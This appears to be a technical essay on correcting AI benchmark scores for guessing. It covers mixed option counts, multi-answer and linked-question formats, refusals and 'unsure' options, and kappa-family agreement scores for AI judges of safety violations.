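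If the share of answers a model knows differs between option counts, the corrections estimate different things. Model A appears to know 80% of the two-option answers and 33% of the ten-option ones, while B appears to know 40% and 56%. Per-question correction estimates the share of this benchmark's answers that a model knows. Grouped correction estimates what that share would be if every option count were equally common. Pooled correction divides the points a model earned above the chance level by the points available above it. This is a reasonable measure of a total score, but it does not correspond to any share of answers known.

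Raw accuracy gives more credit for knowledge on questions with more options. Compared with guessing, knowing the answer adds 0.9 points to the expected raw score on a ten-option question but only 0.5 on a two-option one. Although per-question correction may seem to favour two-option questions, it removes this difference, so each known answer adds one point however many options the question has.

The mix of questions affects the three corrections differently. In the next table, model A's accuracy stays at 90% on two-option questions and 40% on ten-option ones, and only the number of each changes.

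| Two-option / ten-option questions | Raw accuracy | Pooled | Per-question | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 90 | 45.0% | 36.0% | 38.0% | 56.7% |
| 50 / 50 | 65.0% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| 90 / 10 | 85.0% | 72.2% | 75.3% | 56.7% |

The grouped score stays the same, which is useful for comparing two versions of a benchmark with different mixes of questions. But on a benchmark with 90 two-option questions, 56.7% poorly describes how much of the benchmark the model knows.

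### When the ranking changes

Per-question correction can change a ranking, whereas pooled correction never does because it is a linear function of raw accuracy. Counting mistakes is the easiest way to see when per-question correction changes the ranking.

On a question with k options, a wrong answer scores −1/(k − 1), which is k/(k − 1) less than the 1 point for a right answer. The corrected error on a group of k-option questions is therefore the raw error times k/(k − 1). This factor is 2 with two options and 1.11 with ten. The per-question score is a perfect score minus k/(k − 1) for each mistake. Model A's 5 two-option mistakes count as 10 and its 30 ten-option mistakes as 33.3, which leaves 56.7 out of 100. Model B's two-option mistakes count as 30 and its ten-option mistakes as 22.2, which leaves 47.8.

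In this example, one mistake on a two-option question lowers the per-question corrected score as much as 1.8 mistakes on ten-option questions. A got 10 more two-option questions right than B, so B needs to get 18 more ten-option questions right than A to tie. If B had 37 ten-option questions right instead of 30, its raw accuracy would be 72% to A's 65%, but its corrected score would still be lower, at 55.6% to A's 56.7%.

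A model that does better than another at every option count stays ahead under all three corrections. The factor k/(k − 1) is always between 1 and 2, so no mistake counts more than twice as much as another. If the option counts are all fairly high, the factors are almost equal. For questions with four to eight options, they fall from 1.33 to 1.14.

The single-answer questions in *MUSEBENCH*, the arts benchmark, have this range of options, and the published results allow a rough check. Fan and colleagues aimed for 44.67% of all questions to have several right answers. If they met that target, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy of 48.28% overall and 28.91% on the multiple-answer questions implies a raw accuracy of about 63.9% on the single-answer ones. The same calculation for their random baseline gives a chance level of about 19.6%. Pooled correction then gives 55.1%, compared with the published per-question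 score of 55.13%, so the choice between the two methods hardly matters on a benchmark like this.

When a benchmark includes two-option questions, the choice still matters for very strong models. Suppose two models each get 5 of the example's 100 questions wrong, with one model missing only two-option questions and the other only ten-option ones. Both have 95% raw accuracy, but their corrected error rates are 10% and 5.6%.

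### Random error, weights and small groups

Per-question correction gives more influence to the questions where luck matters most. Calculating the resulting loss of precision requires the variance of a single question's corrected score.

Under the know-or-guess model, the probability of a right answer is p = t + (1 − t)/k. The right and wrong scores are k/(k − 1) apart, so the variance is p(1 − p) times the square of k/(k − 1). Substituting p = (1 + t(k − 1))/k and 1 − p = (1 − t)(k − 1)/k gives

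(1 − t)(t + 1/(k − 1))

This expands to t(1 − t) + (1 − t)/(k − 1). The first term would remain even without guessing, because a different sample of questions would contain more or fewer that the model can answer without guessing. The second term comes from luck in guessing, and only this term depends on the number of options. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* describes this random error as lowering the reliability of exam scores.

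| Share known (t) | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The corrected score on a two-option question has nine times the variance of the corrected score on a ten-option question if the model guesses every answer at random, but less than twice the variance if the model knows 90% of the answers.

The formula agrees with a published estimate of the standard error. *MUSEBENCH* probably has about 2,200 single-answer questions. For a model that knows half the answers, the formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points if all the questions had four options and 1.2 points if all had eight. Fan and colleagues got about 1.3 points by resampling.

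If a model knows the same share t of answers at every option count, the most precise average weights each question by the inverse of its corrected score's variance. For a question with k options, that weight is proportional to 1/(t + 1/(k − 1)). For a model that only guesses (t = 0), the weight is k − 1, so a ten-option question should count nine times as much as a two-option one. As t approaches 1, the weights approach 1 − 1/k, which are the weights used in pooled correction, so pooled correction is close to the most precise method for strong models.

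Weighting for precision usually gains little. On the 50-and-50 benchmark, a model that knows half the answers in both groups has a standard error of 7.3 points with per-question correction, 6.7 with pooled correction and 6.6 with the best possible weights. For a model that only guesses, the figures are 7.5, 5.9 and 4.5, and for one that knows 90% they are 3.8, 3.6 and 3.6. Weighting for precision is also safe only if the share known is the same in every group, because otherwise the weighted score estimates a different quantity. Except for models near chance, per-question correction adds less than a point to the standard error, which seems acceptable for a score with a clear meaning.

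In the original example, the 8.9-point gap between A and B has a standard error of about 9.5 points if the two models' results are independent. An evaluator would need four or five times as many questions before a gap of that size would be good evidence of which model is better.

Grouped correction has a more serious problem with random error, because a small group gets as much weight as a large one. If a benchmark has 980 ten-option questions and 20 two-option ones, and a model knows half the answers in each group, the standard error is 1.8 points with per-question correction and 9.7 points with grouped correction. Almost all of the difference comes from the 20 two-option questions.

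This problem would have affected one proposal for MMLU-Pro on the Open LLM Leaderboard, in which ekurtic suggested correcting the score for each option count separately and averaging the results. If every count from three to ten occurs, there are eight groups, so the 83% of questions with ten options would get an eighth of the weight and the other 17% would get the rest. Another user in the thread suggested weighting each group by its number of questions, which solves the problem because it is equivalent to correcting each question individually.

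### Partial knowledge and eliminated options

All of this arithmetic relies on the know-or-guess model, which leaves no room for partial knowledge. Frary gives the example of someone who can rule out one wrong option on each of 15 four-option questions and guesses among the other three. They can expect 5 right and 10 wrong, for a formula score of 1⅔ points instead of zero. In general, someone who rules out e of the k options and then guesses can expect a corrected score of

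e/((k − 1)(k − e))

per question. Giving some credit for this is not a fault in itself. Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys ran an experiment in which they controlled how much partial information people had, and found that scoring methods that gave credit for it were more reliable than marking answers right or wrong.

The credit for ruling out wrong options depends on how many options a question has, which is a problem for mixed benchmarks. Someone who can always rule out half of the options and guesses among the rest earns, on average, 1/(k − 1) points on a question with k options. That is a full point with two options, where ruling out half means knowing the answer, but a third of a point with four options and a ninth with ten. If AI models worked mainly by elimination, per-question correction would not put different formats on the same scale.

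Guo and colleagues made shorter versions of ten-option MMLU-Pro questions, and their results can be used to compare two accounts of guessing. In the elimination account, a model never knows an answer outright, but recognises each wrong option as wrong with probability r, independently of the others, and guesses among whatever is left. Its expected accuracy on k options is (1 − r^k)/(k(1 − r)). In the know-or-guess account, a model either knows the answer or guesses among all the options. Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.3% with two options, which would make r about 0.61. From that score, elimination predicts about 25% with ten options, and know-or-guess predicts 64.5%. The actual result was 58.6%. For Qwen2-7B, elimination predicts 22% and know-or-guess 60%, and the result was 50.1%.

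The know-or-guess model therefore overestimates scores on questions with many options, by 6 to 10 points here, but it is far closer than pure elimination. Other AI models and subjects could behave differently. The remaining error raises every AI model's corrected score on questions with few options, so much of it should cancel out in comparisons between two models on the same benchmark, but not in comparisons between one model's two-option and ten-option categories.

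### Negative scores

The negative marks are necessary because they balance a guesser's lucky answers, though some people object to giving a model −1 for one wrong answer. Clipping each −1/(k − 1) to zero would leave right answers at 1, so the average would again be the raw accuracy.

A negative average can have several causes, including bad luck. In *MUSEBENCH*, GLM-4.5v scored −2.97% on static visual arts and −4.34% on game arts, and Fan and colleagues left both scores in their table. A guesser's score in one category has a standard error of about 2 points, so neither score is much further below zero than one would expect from guessing.

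Scores well below zero are more informative than scores just below it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. Some tests required a yes-or-no judgement and others a choice among several options, so they rescaled each test using its own chance level and kept negative results. GPT-5 scored −0.05 on one test, with a standard error of 0.16, which is consistent with guessing. Mistral Large scored −0.44, with a standard error of 0.18, when judging its own invalid examples of a concept. If that test had two possible judgements, the model agreed with itself only 28% of the time.

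Wrong beliefs can produce corrected scores below zero, and the scores fall further when questions have fewer options. A model that is always wrong scores −1 on two-option questions but only −0.11 on ten-option ones, so a firm misconception pushes the score nine times as far below zero when there are only two options.

Another cause is answers that match none of the options, which the exam rule and the formula with x can score differently. An examiner who treats such an answer as a blank gives it 0, the same as a guess earns on average. An evaluator who sets x to 0 treats it as wrong and gives it −1/(k − 1), so a model that often ignores the answer format can score well below a guesser. In *STEER-ME*, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) avoid this by considering only the probabilities of the valid option letters. They note that models could otherwise appear worse than random guessing because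 of an error that is trivial to fix in practice.

### Which corrections researchers use

*STEER-ME* tests microeconomic reasoning, and the number of answer options varies by skill. Raman and colleagues use the exam rule and call the result normalized accuracy. The formula in their appendix adds up the question scores without dividing by the number of questions, so taken literally it would give a skill with more questions a higher maximum. This is probably a slip, since they say elsewhere that a model's score on a skill is an average. They cite Budescu and Bar-Hillel for the method. Those two recommended against formula scoring for people, but that doesn't contradict using it for models that always answer.

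One of their results shows why the rescaling is worth doing. On four-option questions about maximising profit, GPT-4o scored 33.2% when it had the options while reasoning and 27.1% when it got them only afterwards. The raw score fell by less than a fifth, but the corrected score fell by about three-quarters, from 10.9% to 2.8%. Raman and colleagues found that GPT-4o had often tried each option in the profit function and picked the best, which is impossible without the options.

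They also measure robustness, as a model's lowest normalized accuracy across topic areas such as medicine and sports. This measure can mislead because normalized accuracy has more random error when questions have fewer options. Suppose a model has learned exactly half the answers in each of ten areas and is tested on 100 questions per area. The lowest of its ten scores will average about 41% with ten options per question and about 37% with two, although the model is equally robust in both cases.

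Grouped correction is more common where the groups are different tasks, such as MuSR's subtasks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) uses it to measure whether a model can learn to recognise text written by compressed copies of itself. The model has to name the compression level of a single text (chance level 1/3), pick the text with a given level from two (1/2), or pick it from three (1/3). Each of these formats gets a third of the weight.

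| Format | Chance level | Raw accuracy after training | Chance-corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text, three possible levels | 33.3% | about 38% | about 7% |
| Choice of two texts | 50% | about 61% | about 22% |
| Choice of three texts | 33.3% | about 60% | about 40% |

The model's raw accuracy is the same with two texts as with three, but its corrected score is almost twice as high with three. Equal weights make sense here because each format tests a separate ability, and the number of questions in each reflects only a choice by Izawa and colleagues.

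The three-text result also shows the effect of partial knowledge. The models recognised the most heavily compressed text more than 85% of the time but stayed below 50% on the other two. A model that always recognised that text, and guessed between the others when asked for one of them, would score 67% raw and 50% after correction. It would identify only a third of the answers outright, and the rest of its corrected score would come from elimination.

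Fan and colleagues apply per-question correction to the single-answer questions in *MUSEBENCH* but leave the overall accuracy uncorrected. The overall accuracy combines these questions with ones where the model has to find every right option. Their random baseline scores about 20% on the first kind, 6% on the second, and 13.55% overall. The best model scores 64.62% overall and human experts score 87.18%, a gap of 22.6 points. Correcting the pooled scores with the overall random baseline would widen the gap to 26.1 points.

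## What is the chance level when a question is not a plain choice of one answer?

The chance level is 1/k when a model picks one of k options, exactly one option is right, and each question is scored separately. Benchmarks often mix such questions with other formats, where guessing can earn anything from almost none to more than half of the marks.

### Free answers

When a model has to produce the answer itself, the chance level is usually close to 0, but it depends on how many answers are plausible. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a scale for rating how guessable a benchmark is. Working code and decimal numbers are at the least guessable end of the scale, because they are nearly impossible to guess. Values that recur in a field, such as commonly reported p-values, carry a small risk of being guessed. A yes-or-no question has a chance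 level of 50%, even if it lists no options.

A low score therefore shows more knowledge on free-answer questions than on multiple-choice questions. In *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 91 questions about details in research papers, without answer options or search, and got 17.6% right. On four-option questions, that would be below the 25% expected from guessing, but here nearly all of the score reflects knowledge.

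Removing the answer options lowers scores partly by removing lucky guesses. Under the know-or-guess model, the loss is (1 − t)/k, which is at most 25 points with four options. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a mostly free-answer successor to LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark of biology research tasks. Accuracy fell by 26 to 46 points. If the old questions had at least four options, lost guesses can't explain the whole drop. The new tasks are also harder in other ways, since models often have to find the relevant paper or read a file.

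### Several right answers

On a "select all that apply" question with k statements, each statement is either selected or not, which gives 2^k possible answers, or 2^k − 1 without the empty one. If only an exact match earns credit, someone who guesses uniformly among the non-empty answers is right with probability 1/(2^k − 1). This chance level is 6.7% with four statements and 0.1% with ten.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which measures practical laboratory knowledge that could be used dangerously, has this format. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its questions have four to ten statements and require an exact match. If each number of statements were equally common, the chance level would be 1.9%, and about half of that would come from the four-statement questions. Correcting for chance would then lower a raw score of 40% only to 38.9%.

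The same report covers a related test on human pathogens, on which the models scored between 48.3% and 61%. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio says that a score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists, who answered questions chosen to fit their expertise. If this test has the same format, the experts were far above chance, whereas 31% on four-option questions would be only slightly above it.

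The chance level also depends on how the guesser chooses a set of answers. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) introduces two exact-match benchmarks on defending computer systems. It reports a chance level of 1.7% for the one with up to six options, which is close to 1/63, and 0.63% for the one with up to ten, which is about six times 1/1,023. Questions with fewer options could explain the gap between 0.63% and 1/1,023, and so could a different guessing rule. If two of nine statements are right, a guesser who is equally likely to pick any set succeeds 0.2% of the time, one who first picks the number of statements at random succeeds 0.3% of the time, and one who knows that two are right succeeds 2.8% of the time.

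Instructions can give away some of this information. In *MUSEBENCH*, the arts benchmark, the prompt reveals whether a question has several right answers. If a question does, a guesser can rule out the single-option answers, which raises the chance level for four options from 6.7% to 9.1%.

Partial credit changes the chance level much more. Deason and colleagues also report the Jaccard score, which is the number of options in both the model's answer and the correct one, divided by the number in either. When two of four options are right, a uniform guesser averages 38%, and selecting every option scores 50% even though it is never an exact match.

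Some models come close to selecting every option. On *MUSEBENCH*'s game-art questions, Fan and colleagues found that LongVU, a video model, selected 92% of the right answers. Its score on F1, another measure of overlap, was 67.6%, compared with 59.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. On exact match, however, LongVU scored 1.7% and Claude 18.4%. A partial-credit score therefore needs a baseline for selecting every option as well as one for random guessing.

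### Scores by probability mass

TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, has a score called MC2 that doesn't require the model to pick an answer. The evaluator computes the probability the model gives to each listed answer, rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, and adds up those of the true answers. If m of the k listed answers are true, a model that spreads its probability evenly scores m/k. A model that puts all its probability on one random answer also averages m/k, but its score depends much more on luck.

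Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LOFIT*, report that Llama 2-7B, a 2023 model, scored 43.4% on MC2 and 28.4% on MC1, the version with a single right answer. The MC2 score is hard to interpret by itself because several answers to a question can be true. If 40% of the answers to every question were true, the corrected MC2 score would be 5.7%, and if 45% were true, it would be slightly negative. Correcting MC2 therefore requires knowing how many options each question has and how many of them are true.

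Even m/k assumes that a model without knowledge treats all answers alike, which is doubtful. Unless the evaluator adjusts for length, a model could score below m/k just because the true answers are longer than the false ones.

### Questions scored in linked groups

*Winoground* (2022) tests whether models can connect pictures with word order. Each of its 400 examples has two images and two captions made of the same words in a different order. The model gives a score to each of the four image-caption pairs, and the benchmark turns these into three results:

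- The text score counts an example if the right caption beats the wrong one for both images.
- The image score counts it if the right image beats the wrong one for both captions.
- The group score requires both.

The text score depends on two separate comparisons, so a model that scores pairs at random passes 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% of the time. The same is true of the image score. The group score requires all four comparisons to be right, which happens exactly when the two correct pairs have the two highest scores. This is true for 4 of the 24 ways to order four numbers, so the chance level is 1/6, or 16.7%. Multiplying the chance levels for the text and image scores would give 1/16, which is wrong because the four comparisons use the same four numbers and are not independent.

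*CulturalBench* (2024) has a version that turns each four-option question into four true-or-false questions. If credit required all four answers to be right, a model that flipped a coin for each would score 1/16, or 6.25%, while a guesser who knew that exactly one statement was true could pick one at random and score 25%.

All the models in *Winoground* had group scores below chance, from 1.5% to 14.5%. The standard error for a guesser is 1.9 points, so guessing could explain the 14.5% but not the 1.5%. A model can score that low without consistently matching captions to the wrong images. If it scores one of the two images higher whatever the caption, it gets half of the image comparisons right, but its image score is 0 and so is its group score. *Winoground* gives this explanation for group scores of 0% on images from the same photo series.

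The chance level also depends on how ties are scored. A model that gives every pair the same score fails every *Winoground* example, because the correct pair must score strictly higher. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026) instead splits the credit among tied options, so a model that gives all k options the same score gets 1/k.

Changing the scoring rule can change the chance level without anyone correcting for it. In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue that the group score underestimates models. They instead match captions to images one to one and choose the matching with the highest total score. Under this rule, GPT-4.1's result on *Winoground* rose from 69.75% to 91.38%, above the human score of 85.5%. But Zhu and colleagues also derive that the chance level rose from 1/6 to 1/2, because there are only two possible matchings.

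| | Raw score | Chance level | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, group score | 69.75% | 16.7% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4.1, best matching | 91.38% | 50% | 82.8% |
| Humans, group score | 85.5% | 16.7% | 82.6% |

GPT-4.1 still improves a lot, but its lead over humans shrinks from 5.9 points to 0.2. Even that comparison favors the model, because the crowd workers who set the human score saw one image and one caption at a time, so they couldn't use the fact that each caption belongs to a different image.

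### Credit only for being right every time

Another way to reduce luck is to ask the same question repeatedly with the options changed. In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) made 26 versions of each five-option question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They shuffled the options, replaced wrong ones with "none of the above", or removed most of them. Their strictest score counts a question as correct only if the model gets every version right.

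If a guesser chooses afresh each time, the chance level for getting all M versions of a question with k options right is (1/k)^M. For ten versions with five options, that is about one in ten million. Cavalin and colleagues conclude that a model that gets all ten right is almost certainly not guessing.

That conclusion depends on the guesses being independent. Someone who always picks the first option fails as soon as the right answer moves. But someone who picks one option's text for a bad reason, and sticks to it through every shuffle, is right 1/k of the time. Reordering removes luck that comes from position or random variation, but not luck that comes from a stable, arbitrary preference.

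The strict score also removes more than lucky guesses, so it is better understood as a measure of reliability than as accuracy without guessing. Under the know-or-guess model, with a new guess on each version, it should be about the same as the chance-corrected accuracy. But GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 85% raw, 81% after correction, and 73% on the strict score. MedLlama3, a small medical model, scored 74% raw and 67.5% after correction, but only 18% on the strict score. A model that was right 95% of the time on each version, independently, would pass all 26 versions only 26% of the time.

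Averaging over all the versions creates the opposite problem. Ten of the 26 versions have five options, eight have three and eight have two, so the chance level is 33.3% instead of 20%. BioMistral's score rose from 38% on the original questions to 58% on this average. After correction for chance, it rose from 22.5% to 37%, so about a quarter of the apparent gain came from easier guessing.

### Unreadable answers and refusals

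Models sometimes refuse to answer, or write something that the scoring program can't match to an option. Suppose that a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and its other 20 answers are unreadable. Its score depends on what the evaluator does with those 20:

| Treatment | Two options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 60% | 60% |
| Replace them with random guesses | 70% | 62% |
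| Leave them out | 75% | 75% |

If a share u of the answers is unreadable, counting them as wrong lowers a guesser's expected score from 1/k to (1 − u)/k. Replacing them with random choices keeps the chance level at 1/k but raises the model's own score by u/k on average, which is why the format matters so much in the middle row. Giving each unreadable answer 1/k of a point would have the same average effect without adding randomness.

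The effect is small when nearly all answers are readable. The 1.3% of responses that Encarnación and colleagues replaced in their SafetyBench tests would add about half a point.

Leaving answers out is riskier because a model may fail to answer the hardest questions. Deason and colleagues chart accuracy over only the responses their program could read, but they also give the number of those responses for each model, so readers can see how many are missing. Counting refusals as wrong makes sense for measuring how useful a model is, but on a test of dangerous knowledge it can make a model that refuses to answer appear to lack that knowledge.

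### An option to say "unsure"

Some benchmarks let a model explicitly decline to answer. LAB-Bench therefore reports three numbers: coverage is the share of questions the model answers, precision is the share of those answers that are right, and accuracy is the share of all questions it gets right. Accuracy equals coverage times precision.

On LAB-Bench's database questions, *EMBL AI Librarian* lists almost the same precision for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (50.6%) and GPT-5.4 (50.5%). Their accuracy differed (12.8% and 37.5%) because Claude answered a quarter of the questions and GPT-5.4 answered three-quarters. If each question had four options, not counting any option to decline, comparing 12.8% with a chance level of 25% would make Claude look worse than random guessing, even though half of the answers it gave were right.

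The old exam rule handles this well, since it gives 0 for a blank. A model's average score is then

coverage × (precision − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

where k leaves out the "unsure" option. With four real answers, Claude scores 8.7% and GPT-5.4 scores 25.2%, and a guesser averages 0 however often it declines.

More recent results show why all three numbers are useful. *LabCompiler* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had an accuracy of 83% and a precision of 85% on 108 public LAB-Bench questions about laboratory protocols. Humans had an accuracy of 79% and a precision of 87%, and declined to answer 9% of the questions. The model got more questions right, while humans were right slightly more often when they answered, though both gaps are small for 108 questions.

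Adding an "unsure" option can sharply lower a score. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes three versions of BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark: free answers, multiple choice, and multiple choice with an "insufficient information" option. In *CoRefine* (2026), adding this as a fifth option cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 38.5% to 3.4%. The stated chance level fell only from 25% to 20%, because it assumes that a guesser picks "insufficient information" a fifth of the time. The model picked it far more often, so the 3.4% mainly reflects how often it declined to answer.

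An option such as "unanswerable" can be counted in the chance level if it is sometimes the right answer. *TUBench* (2024), a test of image questions, includes it in the option count for random guessing. It also reports the score for always choosing "unanswerable", the most common correct answer in the test.

The table lists the chance levels for these formats, with the guessing rule that each one assumes.

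| Format | Chance level | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer out of k | 1/k | Uniform guess, always readable |
| Free answer | About 0 | Many plausible answers |
| Select all that apply, exact match | 1/(2^k − 1) | Uniform guess among non-empty sets |
| Select all that apply, Jaccard score | 38% with two of four right | Same guess; selecting everything earns 50% |
| Probability mass (MC2) | m/k | Equal probability for each answer, m of them true |
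| *Winoground* text score or image score | 1/4 | Random pair scores without ties |
| *Winoground* group score | 1/6 | Random pair scores without ties |
| *Winoground* best matching | 1/2 | Random pair scores without ties |
| Four linked true-or-false questions, all required | 1/16 | Independent coin flips |
| Right in all M reorderings | (1/k)^M | Fresh guess each time; 1/k for a guesser who sticks to one option's text |
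| One of k, unreadable answers wrong | (1 − u)/k | Guesser's answers are unreadable with probability u |
| One of k plus "unsure", accuracy | 1/(k + 1) | Uniform guess among all k + 1 options |
| One of k plus "unsure", precision | 1/k | Uniform guess whenever the guesser answers |

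## Which correction fits when some answers are more common than others?

If 5% of requests are harmful, a harmful-request detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate. This is the majority-answer baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Correcting for uniform guessing lowers this only to 90%, because the chance level with two labels is 50% and (0.95 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.9.

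Weather forecasters ran into this problem in 1884, when John Finley, a US Army meteorologist, reported that 96.6% of his tornado forecasts had been right. A critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. One of the scores below comes from that dispute. Others come from psychologists and statisticians who wanted to measure how well two people agree when they label the same material.

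### Seven scores from one table

Many safety benchmarks use an AI judge, a language model that labels other models' responses, for example by whether they break a safety policy. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compared two such judges in *Balanced Accuracy*, using 1,000 responses, of which 83 were violations. The last column adds a judge that never reports a violation.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Silent detector |
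|---|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 | 0 of 83 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 | 0 of 917 |
| Raw accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% | 91.7% |

The silent detector has the highest raw accuracy. Four coefficients, here called the kappa family, correct for chance with the same formula,

(A − e)/(1 − e)

where A is the raw accuracy, or the raw agreement between two labellers, and e is the agreement expected by chance. They differ only in e.

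The uniform-chance coefficient, also called Bennett's S or the Brennan-Prediger coefficient, sets e to 1/k, where k is the number of labels. It is identical to the ordinary correction for guessing. Judge A scores (0.847 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.69.

Cohen's kappa calculates expected agreement from how often each label appears in the judge's verdicts and in the correct labels. Judge A flags 19.6% of the responses, and 8.3% are violations. If its flags were unrelated to the truth, it would correctly flag 0.196 × 0.083 = 1.6% of all responses and correctly pass 0.804 × 0.917 = 73.7%. Expected agreement is therefore 75.4%, and kappa is 0.38.

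Scott's pi assumes that both sides draw their labels from one shared distribution, the average of their two distributions. For Judge A, the average rate of "violation" is 13.95%, so e = 0.1395² + 0.8605² = 76.0%, and pi is 0.36.

Gwet's AC1 assumes that labellers guess only on hard cases, and that hard cases are rare when one label dominates. With two labels, e is 2 × 0.1395 × 0.8605 = 24.0%, which is 1 minus the value of e in Scott's pi. Judge A's AC1 is 0.80.

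The other three scores treat violations and harmless responses separately. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations flagged (75.9%) and the share of harmless responses passed (85.5%), or 80.7%. A judge whose flags are unrelated to the truth scores 50% on average, however often it flags. The Peirce skill score, called Youden's J in medicine, subtracts the false-alarm rate (14.5%) from the detection rate (75.9%), which gives 61.4%. It equals balanced accuracy corrected for a chance level of 50%. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the judge's labels and the true ones, with both coded as zeros and ones.

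| Score | What counts as chance | Judge A | Judge B | Silent detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-chance coefficient | Every label equally likely | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Uniform guesses on hard cases only | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Cohen's kappa | Random labels at each side's own rate | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Scott's pi | Random labels at the average rate | 0.36 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| Matthews correlation | Labels unrelated to the truth | 0.43 | 0.42 | Undefined (0/0) |
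| Peirce skill score | Labels unrelated to the truth | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | Labels unrelated to the truth (0.5) | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The uniform-chance coefficient and AC1 both rank the silent detector first, so neither is suitable for guarding against systems that always give the common answer.

The remaining scores give the silent detector no credit, but they rank the two judges differently. Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi are higher for Judge B, the Peirce score and balanced accuracy are higher for Judge A, and the Matthews correlation is nearly the same for both. The rankings differ because the scores are scaled differently. Judge A's accuracy is 9.3 points above Cohen's expected agreement, and its kappa, Peirce score and Matthews correlation can each be written as these 9.3 points divided by a different number. Kappa divides by 24.6 points, the distance from expected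 to perfect agreement. The Peirce score divides by 15.2, which is what that distance would be for a judge that flagged responses at the true rate of 8.3%. The Matthews correlation divides by 21.9. Judge A flags more than twice as many responses as there are violations, which increases kappa's divisor and lowers the judge's score.

### Kappa in weather forecasting

Meteorologists call Cohen's kappa the Heidke skill score. It compares the share of correct forecasts with the share expected from random forecasts that contain just as many warnings. If a is the number of hits, b false alarms, c misses and d correct all-clears, the usual formula is

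2(ad − bc) / [(a + c)(c + d) + (a + b)(b + d)]

Multiplying the top and bottom of kappa's formula by the square of the number of cases gives the same expression. For Judge A, this equals 93,464/246,464, or 0.38 again.

Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026) use this identity in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*. They asked four models to mark which of nine security-related themes appeared in 263 written comments, and compared the results with human labels. Because a useful theme is absent from most comments, a model can be fairly accurate by rarely marking anything. They therefore call kappa "chance corrected accuracy" and cite the forecasting literature for it. GPT-5 had an average accuracy of 74% but a kappa of only 0.26, while Qwen3-Max had 86% and 0.61.

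### The prevalence objection

The main complaint about kappa is that it depends on how common the rarer label is. In the next table, only the share of responses that are violations changes. Judge A's detection rate stays at 75.9% and its false-alarm rate at 14.5%.

| Violations | Raw accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Matthews correlation | Gwet's AC1 | Peirce skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80.7% | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
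| 8.3% | 84.7% | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 85.4% | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

Kappa falls from 0.61 to 0.08 although the judge is equally good at telling violations from harmless responses in all three rows. Camporese and colleagues use a common verbal scale on which kappa is "substantial" above 0.6, "fair" between 0.2 and 0.4 and "slight" below 0.2. The same judge would get a different label in each row. It is therefore unsafe to compare kappas from test sets with different base rates, or to hold them to a fixed threshold.

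But kappa's fall reflects a real loss of usefulness. At a base rate of 1%, about 95% of Judge A's alarms would be false, which makes the judge much less useful than at 50% to anyone who has to act on them. The Peirce score stays at 0.61 because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

The choice depends on what the score is for. Collot and colleagues want to compare how often different models break a rule, and they argue for the Peirce score. If a model's true violation rate is x, a judge with detection rate D and false-alarm rate F will report a rate of Dx + F(1 − x). The gap between two models' reported rates is therefore the gap between their true rates multiplied by D − F, which is the Peirce score. For models that break a rule in 10% and 20% of responses, Judge A would report 20.6% and 26.8%, a gap of 6.1 points, and Judge B would report 12.4% and 17.3%, a gap of 4.9. Judge A preserves more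 of the difference, though its reported rates are further from the true ones.

A wider gap between two models' reported rates isn't always easier to detect, because false alarms also add random noise. Collot and colleagues give a second example, with 1,000 responses of which 200 are positive. One judge finds 50 of the 200 and wrongly flags 20 other responses, while a second finds 40 with no false alarms. They prefer the first judge, whose Peirce score is 0.225 against 0.200. But if two models again have true rates of 10% and 20%, the first judge would report 4.75% and 7%, and the second 2% and 4%. The second judge's gap is slightly narrower, but its figures are so much less noisy that it needs about a third fewer responses to detect the difference equally reliably. The Matthews correlation correctly ranks the second judge higher, at 0.41 against 0.35.

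Their simulations still support balanced accuracy over the other scores they tried. In 100,000 simulated scenarios, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for raw accuracy and 61.7% for F1, which ignores correctly passed responses. The simulations did not include kappa or the Matthews correlation.

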